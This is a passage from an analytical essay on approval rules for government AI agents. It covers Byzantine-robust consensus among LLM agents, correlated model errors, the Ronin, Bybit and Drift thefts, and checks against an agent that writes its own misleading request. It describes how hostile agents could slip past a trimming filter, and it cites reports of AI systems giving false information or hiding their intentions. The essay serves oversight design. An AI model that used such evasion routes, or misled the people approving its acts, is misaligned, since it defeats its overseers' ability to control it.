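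In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested a simple filter from distributed computing on groups of 15 honest agents, based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and a varying number of hostile agents. Before each honest agent chose its next number, ordinary software removed the f highest and f lowest proposals. Under the 3f + 1 limit, a group of 17 should be able to withstand five hostile agents. Yet with only two, at one standard setting, the agents agreed in just 10% of runs without the filter, compared with all runs with it.

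Those percentages are rough because each comes from only ten runs. Without the filter, the success rate with two hostile agents ranged from 20% to 70% when the researchers changed the number of rounds. The filter's benefit was much more consistent, and it appeared even when the software overestimated the number of hostile agents. With the filter set for six hostile agents, the group reached agreement in every run, whether there were zero, two or four.

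This is good evidence that the agents failed because of how they made decisions, not because of any limit on what a group that size could achieve. It is weaker evidence that the filter would stop a clever attacker, because the hostile agents didn't know the filter existed and pushed toward the ends of the range, where it was bound to remove their proposals. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest range.

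For a yes-or-no decision, the filter gives the thresholds derived earlier. It counts each yes as 1 and each no as 0, then removes the f highest and f lowest votes. A yes remains only if at least f + 1 approvers voted yes, and every remaining vote is a yes only if at least n − f did.

Other designs give more weight to agents that seem more reliable. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, weighted each agent's answer by a measure of its confidence and reported strong performance with six out of seven agents (85.7%) faulty. No vote-counting rule could guarantee that, because six captured approvers who vote together can perfectly imitate an honest majority. The result must depend on the faulty agents behaving in ways that reveal they are faulty. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticizes the design for relying on confidence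 that agents report themselves, which a hostile agent could exaggerate. It proposes instead that each agent calculate its own confidence in the answers it receives.

Leaders are another weak point. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) note that several faulty leaders in a row can greatly delay a group's answer, and that a group may accept a poor answer because its leader proposed it. They propose a leaderless design.

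The two number-agreement experiments used small models far behind the best available at the end of 2026, so their failure rates probably overstate the problem for current agents. Even so, there is little reason to make agents negotiate an approval. Each agent could review the order separately and sign a verdict, and ordinary software could count the signatures. The agents might still all be wrong, especially if they are copies of the same model, but they could not stall while trying to reach agreement.

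## Choosing approvers who are unlikely to be captured together

Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker with an independent 10% chance of capturing each approver can force an act 0.86% of the time. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a single cause, such as a break-in at a computer system they all use, captures all five at once. The chance of a forced act is then

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.0086 \approx 0.058$$

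or 5.8%, almost seven times as high. Adding approvers hardly helps. A 5-of-9 rule cuts the chance of a forced act through independent captures to 0.09%, but the total only falls to 5.1%. However many approvers the designer adds, the total cannot go below 5% if the same cause can reach them all.

The 5% and the 10% are both made up, and nobody has good figures for how often one cause captures a whole group of approvers. But several thefts show how it happens.

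### The Ronin theft

Sky Mavis built Ronin, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together), for its game Axie Infinity. Users could move cryptocurrency to Ronin from the larger Ethereum network through a bridge. Withdrawals required signatures from five of nine computers called validators. On March 23, 2022, an attacker obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency whose value tracks the dollar. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

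According to Sky Mavis' *Back to Building* (2022), the attacker used targeted fake messages to compromise one employee, and through that employee reached the company's systems, which ran four of the nine validators. The fifth signature came from Axie DAO, a separate organization. Axie DAO had let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf in November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

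The attacker therefore had to capture only one party, not the five that the rule seemed to require. If nine independent parties had each held one key, and each had a 10% chance of being captured, the chance of a forced withdrawal would have been 0.09%. Because Sky Mavis held four keys, an attacker without the leftover permission would have had to capture only the company and any one of the other five validators. Even if those five had been independent, the chance would have been 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^5), or 4.1%. The leftover permission raised it to 10%, the same as for a single approver.

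Adding validators would not have helped Ronin if Sky Mavis had run them or been able to sign for them, so the small number of validators, which Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) called the root cause, was only part of the problem. According to the alert, the threshold was only five because some validators had trouble keeping up with the chain, and a higher threshold might have blocked legitimate withdrawals. After the theft, Ronin raised the threshold to eight of nine. Any two validators could then block a withdrawal, which gave Sky Mavis, with its four validators, a veto.

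Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and the signatures were valid. A list of approvers should therefore record everyone who can sign on each approver's behalf, including anyone with temporary permission.

### Two keyholders and one gang

The Brink's-Mat robbers found both guards they needed in the same building. The Northern Bank's vault in Belfast opened only if two managers worked together (Bunn and Sagan, 2014, *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*). When a gang robbed the bank in December 2004, it captured two keyholders in separate homes.

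According to Pedersen, three men went to the home of Chris Ward, a bank official, on the night of December 19. Two held his family while the third drove him to the home of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan. Other gang members had entered McMullan's home by posing as police officers, and they abducted his wife. The next day both men went to work as usual, waited for their colleagues to leave at six, and let the thieves in. The gang took £26.5 million. Prosecutors later charged Ward with taking part willingly and faking his family's kidnapping, but a court acquitted him.

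The two-person rule made this robbery harder because the gang had to control two households at once. But a gang that can hold one family hostage can probably hold two, so a 10% chance of coercing one manager may mean nearly a 10% chance of coercing both, rather than the 1% expected if the two risks were independent. Approvers who live in different cities and whose names are secret would be harder to coerce together, although an insider could identify them, as one did at Brink's-Mat.

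Screening does little to prevent coercion because, as Bunn and Sagan point out, no background check can stop people from acting to protect their families. Insiders also conspire by choice. Conspiracies of several insiders made up about 10% of the crimes in one database they cite. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated such a conspiracy as a highly credible threat.

One event can give several people the same motive. In June 1984 the Indian government attacked Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. That October, two of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards conspired to assassinate her. One was a longstanding guard and her favorite, and the other was new to the job, so length of service did not predict loyalty.

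### Listing who could be captured together

A rule based on f, the number of captures it must withstand, treats every group of that size as equally likely to be captured. Malkhi and Reiter replaced the number with a list of fail-prone sets. Each set is a group of approvers that one cause could plausibly capture together, and the designer assumes that all the approvers captured at any one time belong to a single set. For Ronin, one set should have contained Sky Mavis's four validators and Axie DAO's validator. In 1997 the cryptographers Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer used the same idea, which they called an adversary structure, for groups that compute jointly on secret data.

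To protect a single yes-or-no act, the rule must meet two conditions. No fail-prone set may contain a quorum, because an attacker who captured such a set could force the act. If any one fail-prone set refuses to sign, the remaining approvers must still contain a quorum.

If two fail-prone sets, A and B, together include every approver, no rule can both stop an attacker who captures either set from forcing an act and let the remaining approvers authorize one. If the attacker captures A, everyone left belongs to B, so the members of B must be able to authorize an act on their own. But then an attacker who captures B instead can force one.

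Preventing conflicting orders requires a stricter condition, that no three fail-prone sets together include every approver. Suppose three such sets, A, B and C, did. There must be one quorum entirely outside A, in case A's members refuse to sign, and another entirely outside B for the same reason. Anyone who belongs to both quorums is outside A and B, and so must be in C. An attacker who captures C therefore controls every approver the two quorums share, and can have them sign both orders.

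The earlier limits are special cases of these conditions. If any f of the n approvers could be captured together, n must be at least 2f + 1 to keep two such groups from including everyone, and at least 3f + 1 to keep three from doing so.

Fail-prone sets describe real organizations better than a single number does, but the designer has to identify the right sets. Someone working from Ronin's organization chart would have wrongly put Axie DAO in a set of its own. Listing every conceivable conspiracy would also fail, because two of the sets would soon cover all the approvers, and no rule could then satisfy the conditions.

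### The president, a court and Congress

Suppose an American concurrence rule has five approvers: the president, the attorney general, the defense secretary, a court and Congress. The president can fire the attorney general and the defense secretary, so all three belong in one fail-prone set. The court and Congress each form their own set.

| Rule | Can the executive act alone? | Can the court and Congress act without the executive? |
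|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 of 5 | Yes | No |
| 4 of 5 | No | No |
| 5 of 5 | No | No |
| Two of the three sets | No | Yes |

A 3-of-5 rule gives the executive complete control, since its three members can authorize anything by themselves and the other two approvers can authorize nothing without at least one of them. Raising the threshold to four prevents the executive from acting alone but still lets it block everything. Only the last rule prevents any one set from either forcing or blocking an act.

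If each set has an independent 10% chance of capture, an attacker can force an action 10% of the time under a 3-of-5 rule, and 2.8% of the time under a rule that requires two of the three sets. The president's signature can stand for the whole executive set. Also requiring the attorney general and the defense secretary to sign might catch a mistake, but it offers little protection against a president who can replace them.

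Dismissing these officials takes time and attracts attention, which gives them some independence. In October 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the Watergate special prosecutor. His deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order.

The rule can protect a single act because no two of the three sets together include everyone. All three together do, so the earlier limit for three authorities applies again when orders may conflict and delays are uncertain. The agent would again need a shared record, or the rule would need a fourth authority outside all three sets.

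#### Removal powers and the fourth authority

An independent federal commission may now be a weaker candidate for that fourth place than it once was. For decades, laws allowed the president to remove the members of many such bodies only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business competition and consumer protection, and overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove at will those who exercise executive power on his behalf.

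The ruling directly concerned one commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely remove members of dozens of others at will. In an approval rule, those members therefore belong in the executive's fail-prone set. If a rule required approval from any three of the president, two commissions and a court, a president who could replace uncooperative commissioners could act without the court.

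The exceptions are narrow. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's distinct historical tradition, which a new body for approving AI agents could hardly share. The Court also left open whether Congress can protect judges on specialized bodies such as the Tax Court, who lack the constitutional tenure of ordinary federal judges. A designer who wants the approving court to be a separate set should choose judges with that tenure, because only Congress can remove them, through impeachment.

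Those judges still owe their appointments to a president and the Senate. In *Slaughter*, Republican presidents had appointed all six justices in the majority, and Democratic presidents had appointed all three dissenters. But *Cook* went against the president, and the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* notes that Roberts wrote the majority opinion in both cases. Appointing judges gives a president less influence over them than the power to remove them would, because the president can't fire a judge who refuses. Drawing judges at random from appointees of different presidents would reduce that influence further.

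People who control appointments can also use that power to block acts. The Congressional Research Service explains that if a commission needs a minimum number of members to act, the Senate can stop it by refusing to confirm nominees. If a law required such a commission to approve an act, the Senate could prevent that approval without bribing or threatening anyone.

Political parties create a more serious problem for the three-set rule. If the president's party controls Congress and its members there follow the president's lead, the executive and Congress form a single fail-prone set. That set and the court's set together include every approver, so no rule can reliably prevent both forced and blocked acts. One response is to count Congress as approving only when leaders of both parties sign. The president's party could then no longer force an act by itself, but it could still block one.

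The Congressional Research Service describes a similar option for commissions, on which the president's party usually holds a bare majority. If decisions required a supermajority, at least one member from the other party would have to agree. The Service also warns that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act. Constitutional law also limits who may hold a veto, so a grouping that works mathematically may not be lawful.

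### When extra approvers reduce security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints passages that describe three ways this could happen.

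Most directly, an added component can bring down all the others. In Sagan's example, a spare aircraft engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures were destructive in this way. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing (an invented figure) and the plane can fly on any one of them, the chance of a crash is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three.

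An approver who can only sign or refuse can do limited harm. But even if captures are independent and each approver has a 10% chance of being captured, adding a sixth approver to a 3-of-5 rule without raising the threshold increases the chance of a forced act from 0.86% to 1.6%. An approver who also gains access to the computers that collect the signatures may be able to compromise everyone else's signatures.

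People may also work less carefully when they believe that others will do the job, which Sagan called social shirking. Guards and judges can shirk in this way, unlike redundant engines, because they know that they have backups. This matters most for rules that rely on any one careful approver to stop a bad order. If every approver assumes that the others have read the file, an order could get five signatures without anyone having read it.

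People may also take bigger risks because they trust the backup. Sagan saw this in the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Each critical joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals called O-rings. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the company that made the boosters first supported a delay because of the cold, then changed their minds after an official reminded them of the second seal. But the cold had stiffened both seals. Others have explained the decision by pressure to launch on schedule or by a culture that had gradually come to accept the risks, so overconfidence in the second seal may be only part of the cause. In government, officials might give an agent more dangerous powers because several authorities have to approve their use.

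Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards influence one another but argued that the effect can also be positive. A larger force has enough people to put two on every critical task. One traitor could be disastrous among five guards facing three attackers but should make little difference among twenty. Guards who expect to win are also less likely to run away.

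Bunn showed that Sagan's results on shirking depended heavily on how guards' effectiveness was assumed to fall as more were added. Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by a fixed factor for each extra guard. The table shows the resulting chance that at least one guard does the job.

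| Guards | Subtract 15 points per extra guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found the multiplying models more plausible because facilities around the world employ large guard forces, which would make little sense if six guards were useless. But nobody had public data on how strong the effect was, and Bunn suggested measuring it in exercises with mock attackers. An authority could test approvers in a similar way by occasionally sending them a test order they ought to refuse.

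Simulation has not settled the disagreement. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) reported that a computer model of a guard force supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. In an earlier version of the paper, overconfidence alone did not make security backfire. The model in that version assumed that infiltration becomes more likely when the guard force outgrows the capacity to supervise it. It therefore shows what would follow if Sagan were right about infiltration, which is weaker support than an observation of real guards.

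Sagan's warning is most useful as a reason to give each approver a separate job. If the court must judge whether an order is lawful and an auditor must confirm the facts behind it, neither can assume the other has done its work. Recruiting more approvers in a hurry is also risky because it can lead to weaker background checks and less training, a concern Bunn raised about guards.

### Approvers who rely on similar AI models

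Approvers with different employers, appointers and computer systems may still get their advice from the same source. Suppose the White House, a court and a congressional committee each ask an AI model whether a proposed order is lawful. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, all three may approve an unlawful order without communicating.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time.

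At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often overruled correct minorities. An authority that consults several models could therefore have a person look more closely when they disagree, although 15 models might disagree too often for a person to investigate every case.

AI approvers built on models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in one dataset, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though there was no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors.

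More accurate models can be safer even when they share more of their mistakes. Suppose two weak models are each wrong on 20% of orders and make the same mistake on half of those. Both will mislead their users on the same 10% of orders. Two strong models that are each wrong on 5% of orders and share 90% of their mistakes will both mislead their users on only 4.5%. But one strong model alone would mislead its user on 5%, so adding the second provides much less protection than you would expect from a separate model.

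High confidence does not reliably show that an answer shared by several models is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample was small and at least one of the comparisons was not statistically significant, so the study is only suggestive evidence that models from different companies share errors.

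Authorities that rely on the same model can all belong to one fail-prone set. If the president, the court and Congress all follow that model's advice, the set includes every approver, and no choice of threshold can help. If only two of them do, their set and the remaining authority's set together include everyone, so even a single act can't be protected. This way of counting is pessimistic, because a judge can reject a model's advice, while a captured approver can't reject an attacker's instructions. It becomes more realistic as approvers start to sign whatever the model recommends. Even if the authorities use different models, an attacker who can deceive one with a forged document may also deceive the others.

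Authorities can measure the overlap before choosing their advisers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, then calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each misjudge 20 of 100 past orders, and both are wrong on 15 of the same orders, with the same wrong answer each time. At least one is wrong on 25 orders, so the share is 15/25, or 60%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about four orders, and the share would be at most about 11%.

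Models that rarely failed together on past orders may still fail together on a new one, particularly if an attacker has designed it to mislead them. At least one authority should therefore have its own staff examine the evidence and write down a conclusion before anyone there consults a model.

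## Making sure approvers see what they approve

Honest approvers who keep their keys safe can still authorize a theft if they all see the same false description of what they are signing. Raising the threshold does not help, because a shared screen, like the forged report mentioned earlier, can mislead every approver at once.

### Three executives and one web page

On the night of February 21, 2025, Ben Zhou, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, logged on at home to approve a transfer between two company accounts. According to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report, nobody at Bybit could make such a transfer alone, so Zhou and two other executives had to sign off. Half an hour later, the chief financial officer called to say the ether was gone. North Korean hackers had taken about $1.5 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft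 up to then.

Bybit kept the money in a multisignature wallet that required three signatures, and the signers used a web page from an outside provider, Safe. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the signers reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer. The request they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet.

Early accounts, including Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), said the hackers had broken into the signers' own devices. The security firm Sygnia then traced the attack to the computer of a Safe developer, which the hackers used to alter the web page's code. As The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports, Sygnia found the altered code on every computer that started or signed the transaction, but no sign that the hackers had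 broken into Bybit's systems. The dedicated signing computers that Trail of Bits recommended would therefore have loaded the same altered page.

Bybit (2025) stressed that investigators had found its infrastructure intact, and the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) said that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in the wallet's contracts or source code. These statements can both be true, because the wallet correctly counted three valid signatures but nothing in it compared the description on the screen with the request being signed.

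Zhou, who signed last, could also have checked the request on his hardware device's own screen, but he said afterwards that he had not verified the details there, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. Checking might not have been enough. Rivas and colleagues show that such devices display the important part of a request as a string of code that few people can read. Bybit had also approved a legitimate request of a similar form the month before.

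Bybit's own AI system for inspecting suspicious withdrawals did not stop the theft either. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point says that a transaction may look normal to such a system when an attacker has gained access through deception.

### Old approvals at Drift

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $280 million on April 1, 2026, according to Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026). A five-member Security Council controlled Drift's settings, and any two members could authorize a change that took effect immediately.

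BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an analysis from two days after the theft, concludes that the attacker used misleading requests to get two members to sign harmful changes, then saved the signed changes for later, all without stealing any keys. BlockSec worked from public records and Drift's first statements, so it is uncertain exactly what the two members thought they were signing.

A signed transaction on Solana normally expires within minutes. The attacker avoided this by using a durable nonce, a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid until someone cancels it. Durable nonces have legitimate uses, such as signing on a computer that stays offline. Members who changed their minds after signing could not cancel their signatures unless they controlled the nonce.

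The attacker apparently had two approvals by March 23. Four days later Drift changed the council's membership, which invalidated them, but by March 30 the attacker had obtained two more. BlockSec suggests that this may have helped the attacker, because members expect unusual administrative requests during a membership change. That is plausible, but BlockSec offers no testimony from the members.

The attacker used the approvals to take control of the platform within seconds, then loosened the withdrawal limits and emptied the accounts in about 12 minutes. *Inside the Drift Exploit*, by the security vendor Range, adds that Drift had until recently imposed a delay on administrative changes, typically of 24 to 72 hours.

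Drift plans to reopen after two independent audits, with a new group of signers that includes people from other organizations. This group should be harder to compromise all at once, but its members could still sign the same misleading request.

### Remedies and their costs

The table gives a rough judgment of how five remedies would have affected the two thefts.

| Remedy | Bybit | Drift |
|---|---|---|
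| A separate display that people can read | Would probably have exposed the false transfer | Would probably have exposed the misleading requests |
| Signatures tied to the exact act | Already in place | Already in place |
| Approvals that expire | No effect, because the attacker used them at once | Would have left the attacker much less time |
| A delay before the act | Time to cancel, if someone was watching | Time to cancel, if someone was watching |
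| Limits on what approvers can authorize | Could have ruled out handing over the wallet | Could have kept the withdrawal limits in place |

#### Separate displays

A separate display helps only if it does not share the software the attacker has altered. Trail of Bits recommends that signers run a checking program on another computer and compare its result, character by character, with the one on the hardware device. This takes time and concentration, so busy people may skip it.

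An attacker's chance of success also depends on what happens when one approver notices a mismatch. Suppose an attacker has altered the main display, and each of five approvers independently has a 50% chance of noticing. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the attacker succeeds if at least three miss it, which has a 50% chance of happening. If anyone who notices can pause the request for everybody, all five have to miss it, and the chance falls to 0.5^5, or 3.1%. But a single captured approver can then pause legitimate acts, so a pause should last only as long as the others need to look again.

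#### Approval of the exact act

Binding an approval to its content protects approvers against later changes, but not against a false description at the time of signing. Digital signatures already bind approvals to an exact text, and at Bybit they covered exactly the request that the attackers wanted.

A signature can also leave out something that affects the approval. OpenZeppelin's *The Notorious Bug Digest #9* describes a flaw in which signatures covered the request but not the rule for counting approvals. One party could choose a rule that needed only a signer it controlled, without the other signers knowing. The fix made each signature cover the request and the rule, so changing either invalidates every signature.

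Exact approvals are hard to write for AI agents, which often choose each step only after seeing the result of the last. If officials approve a fixed list of commands, the agent has to return for approval whenever something unexpected happens. If they approve a goal such as "clean up the database", the approval hardly limits the agent. A workable compromise is to approve boundaries, such as which records the agent may change, how many, and until when.

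#### Expiry

If approvals never expire, an attacker can collect them slowly. Suppose each of five approvers has a 2% chance each week of being tricked into signing a harmful request, and the rule requires two of them to sign. If approvals last only a week, the attacker has to trick two people in the same week, and the chance of that happening at some point in 26 weeks is about 9.5%. If approvals last indefinitely, the attacker can trick the two people in different weeks, and the chance rises to 68%.

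Drift's change of membership had the same effect as an expiry date, and the attacker started again. Expiry makes it harder for an attacker to repeat a deception in time, but it doesn't make a deceptive request less convincing.

Brooks (2026), in *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit*, reports that Solana's developers have proposed removing durable nonces, with deactivation planned for 2027. Legitimate users, such as exchanges and custodians that sign on offline computers, would have to find another way to sign transactions.

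Courts and legislatures are much slower than computers, so their approvals would have to last longer. If up to C days can pass between the first signature and the last, and D more days must pass before the act, an approval must last at least C + D days. With five days to collect signatures and a two-day delay, the minimum is seven days.

#### Delay

A delay gives approvers time to withdraw their approval, but they need a reason to look again. Bybit's executives learned of the theft because the money was missing. During a delay, the money would still have been there and the altered page would still have shown a routine transfer, so someone would have had to examine the pending request through another system to detect the attack.

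Changes to the rules also need a delay, at least as long as the delay on the acts that the rules govern. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recommends delays for large withdrawals, which would have given Bybit time to freeze the funds. But the Bybit signers approved a change of control, and the withdrawals came afterwards. If the withdrawal delay had been part of the wallet's own rules, the attackers could have used that control to remove it.

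A delay blocks urgent acts while it lasts. It also gives captured approvers another way to obstruct, since they can sign and then withdraw just before the deadline, forcing everyone to start again.

#### Limits on scope

Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's wallet could do far more than Bybit needed. A wallet that could only transfer money would have had no function for handing over control, and its requests would have been simple enough to show in plain language. Narrow powers therefore make approvals easier to understand as well as less dangerous.

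Limits make an organization less flexible. It will eventually need to do something they forbid, so somebody must have the power to change them. At Drift, the same two approvals were enough to take over the platform and remove its safeguards. A separate, stricter rule for changing the limits would have forced the attacker to deceive more people.

### What the allied guidance says about human approval

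On May 1, 2026, cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), it is these allies' first guidance specifically on agents, and it may influence what the American government requires of its suppliers.

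The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would exclude most acts for which a government might want several authorities to agree. But the guidance also covers the possibility that an agent will move into riskier work, and recommends that:

- system designers or operators decide when an act needs human approval, and never leave that to the agent
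- agents get approval before any high-impact act, with checkpoints for acts such as resetting a system or deleting critical records
- several agents approve acts with moderate stakes, while high-stakes acts need human approval as well as agreement among agents
- a person review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead

The guidance also warns that if a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker can later exploit a stale "allow" decision. The agencies recommend checking permissions again for every request. That would catch a permission that an official had since withdrawn, but a signature obtained by deception would still pass unless it had expired or someone had cancelled it.

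The agencies recommend comparing agents' reports with system logs, using several independent monitoring systems, and keeping agents from writing to the logs. These recommendations matter most when the agent itself describes the proposed act to the approvers. The agencies do not say how many people should approve a high-stakes act.

### When the agent writes its own request

An agent that drafts its own request for approval can mislead every approver at once, as Safe's altered page did. It may be mistaken, or an attacker may have hidden instructions in a document it read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions.

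Suppose a ministry's agent asks to stop benefit payments to 4,000 people and reports that they have all claimed twice. A court and an auditor must both approve the request. The agent attaches 30 case files, all showing obvious double claims. The approvers learn very little from these files because the agent chose them.

The court could instead pick 30 names at random from the list and get their files directly from the benefits office. If a tenth of the people on the list had done nothing wrong, the chance of finding at least one of them would be

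$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

An auditor who drew another 30 names would raise the chance to 99.8%. A second AI model that summarized the agent's 30 chosen files would not help in the same way, because its summary could not show what the agent had left out.

Sampling is unlikely to catch abuse aimed at only a few people. If someone had used the agent to add one political opponent to the list, a sample of 30 would include that person less than 1% of the time. Software outside the agent's control could compare all 4,000 names with the claims records. The ministry could also notify everyone on the list during the delay, since people wrongly accused have a strong reason to object. But a notice would also warn anyone who was committing fraud.

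The records must come from a source the agent could not have changed. If the agent has spent months updating the benefits database, the court's files may contain errors the agent made. The court would then need earlier copies or the original claim forms, which cost money to keep and take longer to read than a summary.

The approvers also need a description of the action that doesn't come from the agent. Separate software could translate the agent's commands into plain language, and the benefits system could refuse any command that differed from the one the authorities had signed. Otherwise the court might check all the evidence for stopping the payments and unknowingly approve deleting the records.

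### Too many requests to read

People who approve many similar requests may stop examining them, a problem often called approval fatigue. The allied guidance relies heavily on human approval but does not discuss this.

The Bybit theft offers some evidence of the danger. The signers trusted a readable but false description of what they were signing over an accurate one that was hard to read. Officials may likewise trust an agent's clear summary instead of checking a thick file of records. Rivas and colleagues consider it very likely that people will sign without checking, and CertiK calls the practice widespread among ordinary cryptocurrency users. Neither measures how often it happens, and hard-to-read code may explain the missed check at Bybit just as well as habit does.

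If an agent makes 100 requests a day and each takes five minutes to review, one approver needs more than eight hours a day to review them all. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the approver will see a harmful one about once every 100 working days. Someone who approves everything unread will be right 99.99% of the time, so an approver's good record is not evidence that they read the requests.

Test orders, suggested earlier as a way to detect shirking, would reveal the difference. An approver who misses half of all harmful requests has about a 0.1% chance of catching ten tests in a row. The system that carries out orders must recognize tests and refuse to act on them, even if enough approvers sign.

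Approvers would have more time for each request if they received fewer. The guidance recommends classifying acts by their likely impact and reversibility, which would let officials reserve their attention for the most serious ones. An attacker could respond by splitting a large act into small ones. If an agent can make payments of less than $10,000 without approval, a thousand of them could add up to nearly $10 million. The limit should therefore apply to the total over a day or a month as well as to each payment.

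## Planning for lost keys, silent approvers and emergencies

In the fall of 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held a month-long election for seven positions but could not decrypt the result. The election used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. Decryption required the private keys of all three election committee members, who acted as trustees, and one of them, Moti Yung, had lost his.

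*IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the association's reason for requiring all three keys, which was to prevent any two trustees from colluding to find out the result or read individual votes. On November 21 the association announced that it would repeat the election and require only two of the three keys. According to heise online's *WTF*, it also promised a clear procedure for handling keys, and Yung resigned as a trustee.

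The new rule allows the collusion that the old one prevented. To compare the risks, suppose for illustration that each trustee independently has a 2% chance of losing a key and a 1% chance of being willing to collude.

| Rule | Nobody can read the result | Enough trustees collude to read votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.001% |

With these figures, the change makes an unreadable result about 50 times less likely and collusion about 300 times more likely, though still rare. After the key was lost, the association had to hold a second month of voting, and everyone soon knew why. But two trustees who secretly decrypt ballots may leave no trace, and nobody can make those votes secret again.

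A commenter on Schneier's blog proposed a 3-of-5 rule, which would keep the protection against two colluding trustees and still work if two keys were lost. It does better than 2 of 3 on both counts, but the association would have to find two more trustees. A 2-of-3 rule is probably good enough for a learned society choosing its officers, but an election in which exposed votes could endanger people would justify the extra trustees.

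A 2-of-3 rule has only one spare key. After one loss, both remaining trustees must approve every action, so a permanent group of approvers should issue new shares promptly.

### What commanders could do without the president

In the 1950s, the United States turned to predelegation, giving subordinates advance permission to act under stated conditions in case a surprise attack killed the president or cut him off from his forces.

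Knight-Boyle recounts that President Eisenhower began authorizing nuclear use in advance in April 1956, when he let air defense forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. The permission covered only one kind of attack, but it could have led to many nuclear explosions. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) describes war plans that included the possible use of thousands of air defense weapons.

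In 1959 Eisenhower approved broader instructions for a few top commanders, including the head of the Strategic Air Command. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes two conditions for using nuclear weapons under these instructions. There had to be a major attack, such as missiles fired at the United States from a submarine or a large assault on American forces abroad, and the commander had to have no time or no way to contact the president. The permission ended as soon as the commander could reach the president or a successor.

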